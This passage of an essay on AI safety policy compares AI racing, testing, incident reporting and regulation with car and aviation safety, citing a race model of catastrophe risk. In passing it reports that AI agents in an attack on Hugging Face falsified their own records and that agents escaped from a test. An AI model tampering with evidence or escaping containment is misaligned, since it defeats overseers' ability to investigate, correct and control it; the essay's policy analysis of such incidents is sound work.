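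This result is more hopeful than the earlier example of two carmakers who both leave out a safety device, but it depends on companies believing that a disaster would ruin them. The *λ* in the formula is the risk to the companies' profits, so it excludes a disaster that kills strangers but leaves the developers in business. Airlines lost an average of only about 1% of their share value after a fatal crash. If AI companies expect to survive their accidents as easily, they are in the low-risk part of the model, where companies race.

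Secrecy also makes pacing harder. In a version of the model where companies hide new abilities until release, a company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so breaking an informal truce becomes more tempting. Carmakers could buy a competitor's car and take it apart, but AI developers cannot examine one another's unreleased systems. Outside audits could therefore support restraint if the auditors told each company what the others have.

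Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule might slow AI development and reduce its risk. In his model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace that was best for the three of them together, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

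Those figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from another group's worked example, and the model also assumes the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists. The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly, so most of the benefit is lost. Requiring every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. The White House Accord does not limit speed either, so in the model it would not slow the race.

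Gan also finds that if each company published every advance immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. The carmakers' 1955 patent agreement removed the reward for inventing pollution controls in the same way. That was harmful because the controls would have cleaned the air, but removing the reward for building a more dangerous AI model might help. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever was published.

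### Where AI differs from cars and aircraft

The victims of an AI accident may have no dealings with the company responsible. Hugging Face and the Australian government, for example, were not customers who could have picked a safer model. Lawsuits may not make up for the missing pressure from customers, because the main US law on computer hacking requires proof that someone intended the break-in, and it is unclear who intended anything when an agent acts by itself. Cars harm outsiders too, but governments found ways to deal with it. Emission limits made carmakers clean up exhaust that their customers would not have paid to clean, and Euro NCAP put pedestrian protection into a car's overall rating. In both cases somebody other than the buyer had to demand the improvement. Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason to expect less from competition in AI, but it does not make regulation any less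 likely to work.

A more serious problem is that frontier AI developers can't count on learning from many accidents, as the car and aviation industries did. Car safety improved through the study of hundreds of thousands of deaths, and the FAA required most cockpit warning systems only after a crash. Amodei warns that the most powerful AI may come to resemble nuclear weapons material and threaten humanity as a whole. If so, investigating a disaster and then mandating safeguards might come too late.

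Developers can learn earlier by studying near misses, and there were many in 2026. They can also put a model through the same situation thousands of times, as engineers at Farnborough did with a Comet cabin in a water tank. In some respects, that makes AI easier to study than a crashed aircraft. But unlike an aircraft, AI agents can tamper with the evidence, and some of those in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own records. Developers could also learn a lot from small escapes and still not foresee the failure that matters most.

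No test for AI is as well established as crashing a car into a wall. Amodei says this is one reason Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew how best to measure the risks. But the wall test was also crude. Few real crashes resemble it, and NHTSA had been publishing results for about 15 years before Kahane showed that drivers of better-scoring cars were about 19% less likely to die in a head-on crash. Researchers could check AI tests the same way, by seeing whether models that behave better in a test also cause fewer incidents in use. Until they do, regulators who rely on test scores will sometimes wrongly block or approve a model.

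Laws also take effect slowly compared with the pace of AI development. The stability control mandate took six years from Congress's order to full effect, and the braking standard will take eight or more. A rule that names a particular danger or model size could be out of date before it applies. LawAI makes this criticism of California's law, which covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will overtake today's largest, and it is unclear whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was above the limit. Amodei's proposal has the same kind of threshold. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their models, and letting officials add new kinds of reportable incident without a new law.

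Once a rule exists, however, AI companies can comply much faster than carmakers. Automatic braking will not reach 95% of American cars until about 2045, because old cars stay on the road. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it for every user at once. It cannot do this with a model whose weights people have downloaded, so there is good reason to test such models especially carefully before release.

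Finally, sharing what a developer learns about safety can be dangerous. A warning about a confusing approach chart doesn't help a terrorist or give a rival airline an advantage, but a full account of how agents escaped from a test could teach an attacker the same method or show a competitor how to build a more capable agent. OpenAI's policy allows disclosure to be delayed for security reasons, and a company could easily use that as an excuse to hide something embarrassing.

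Removing names, as airlines do, would not help much, because there are only about five frontier developers and the others could often guess whose model had failed. Releasing information in stages would work better. The developers at risk would get the technical details first, in confidence, and the public would get a general account once those developers had fixed the weakness. Accascina adds that the company involved should be able to correct errors and point out specific dangers, but should not decide alone whether it is safe to publish.
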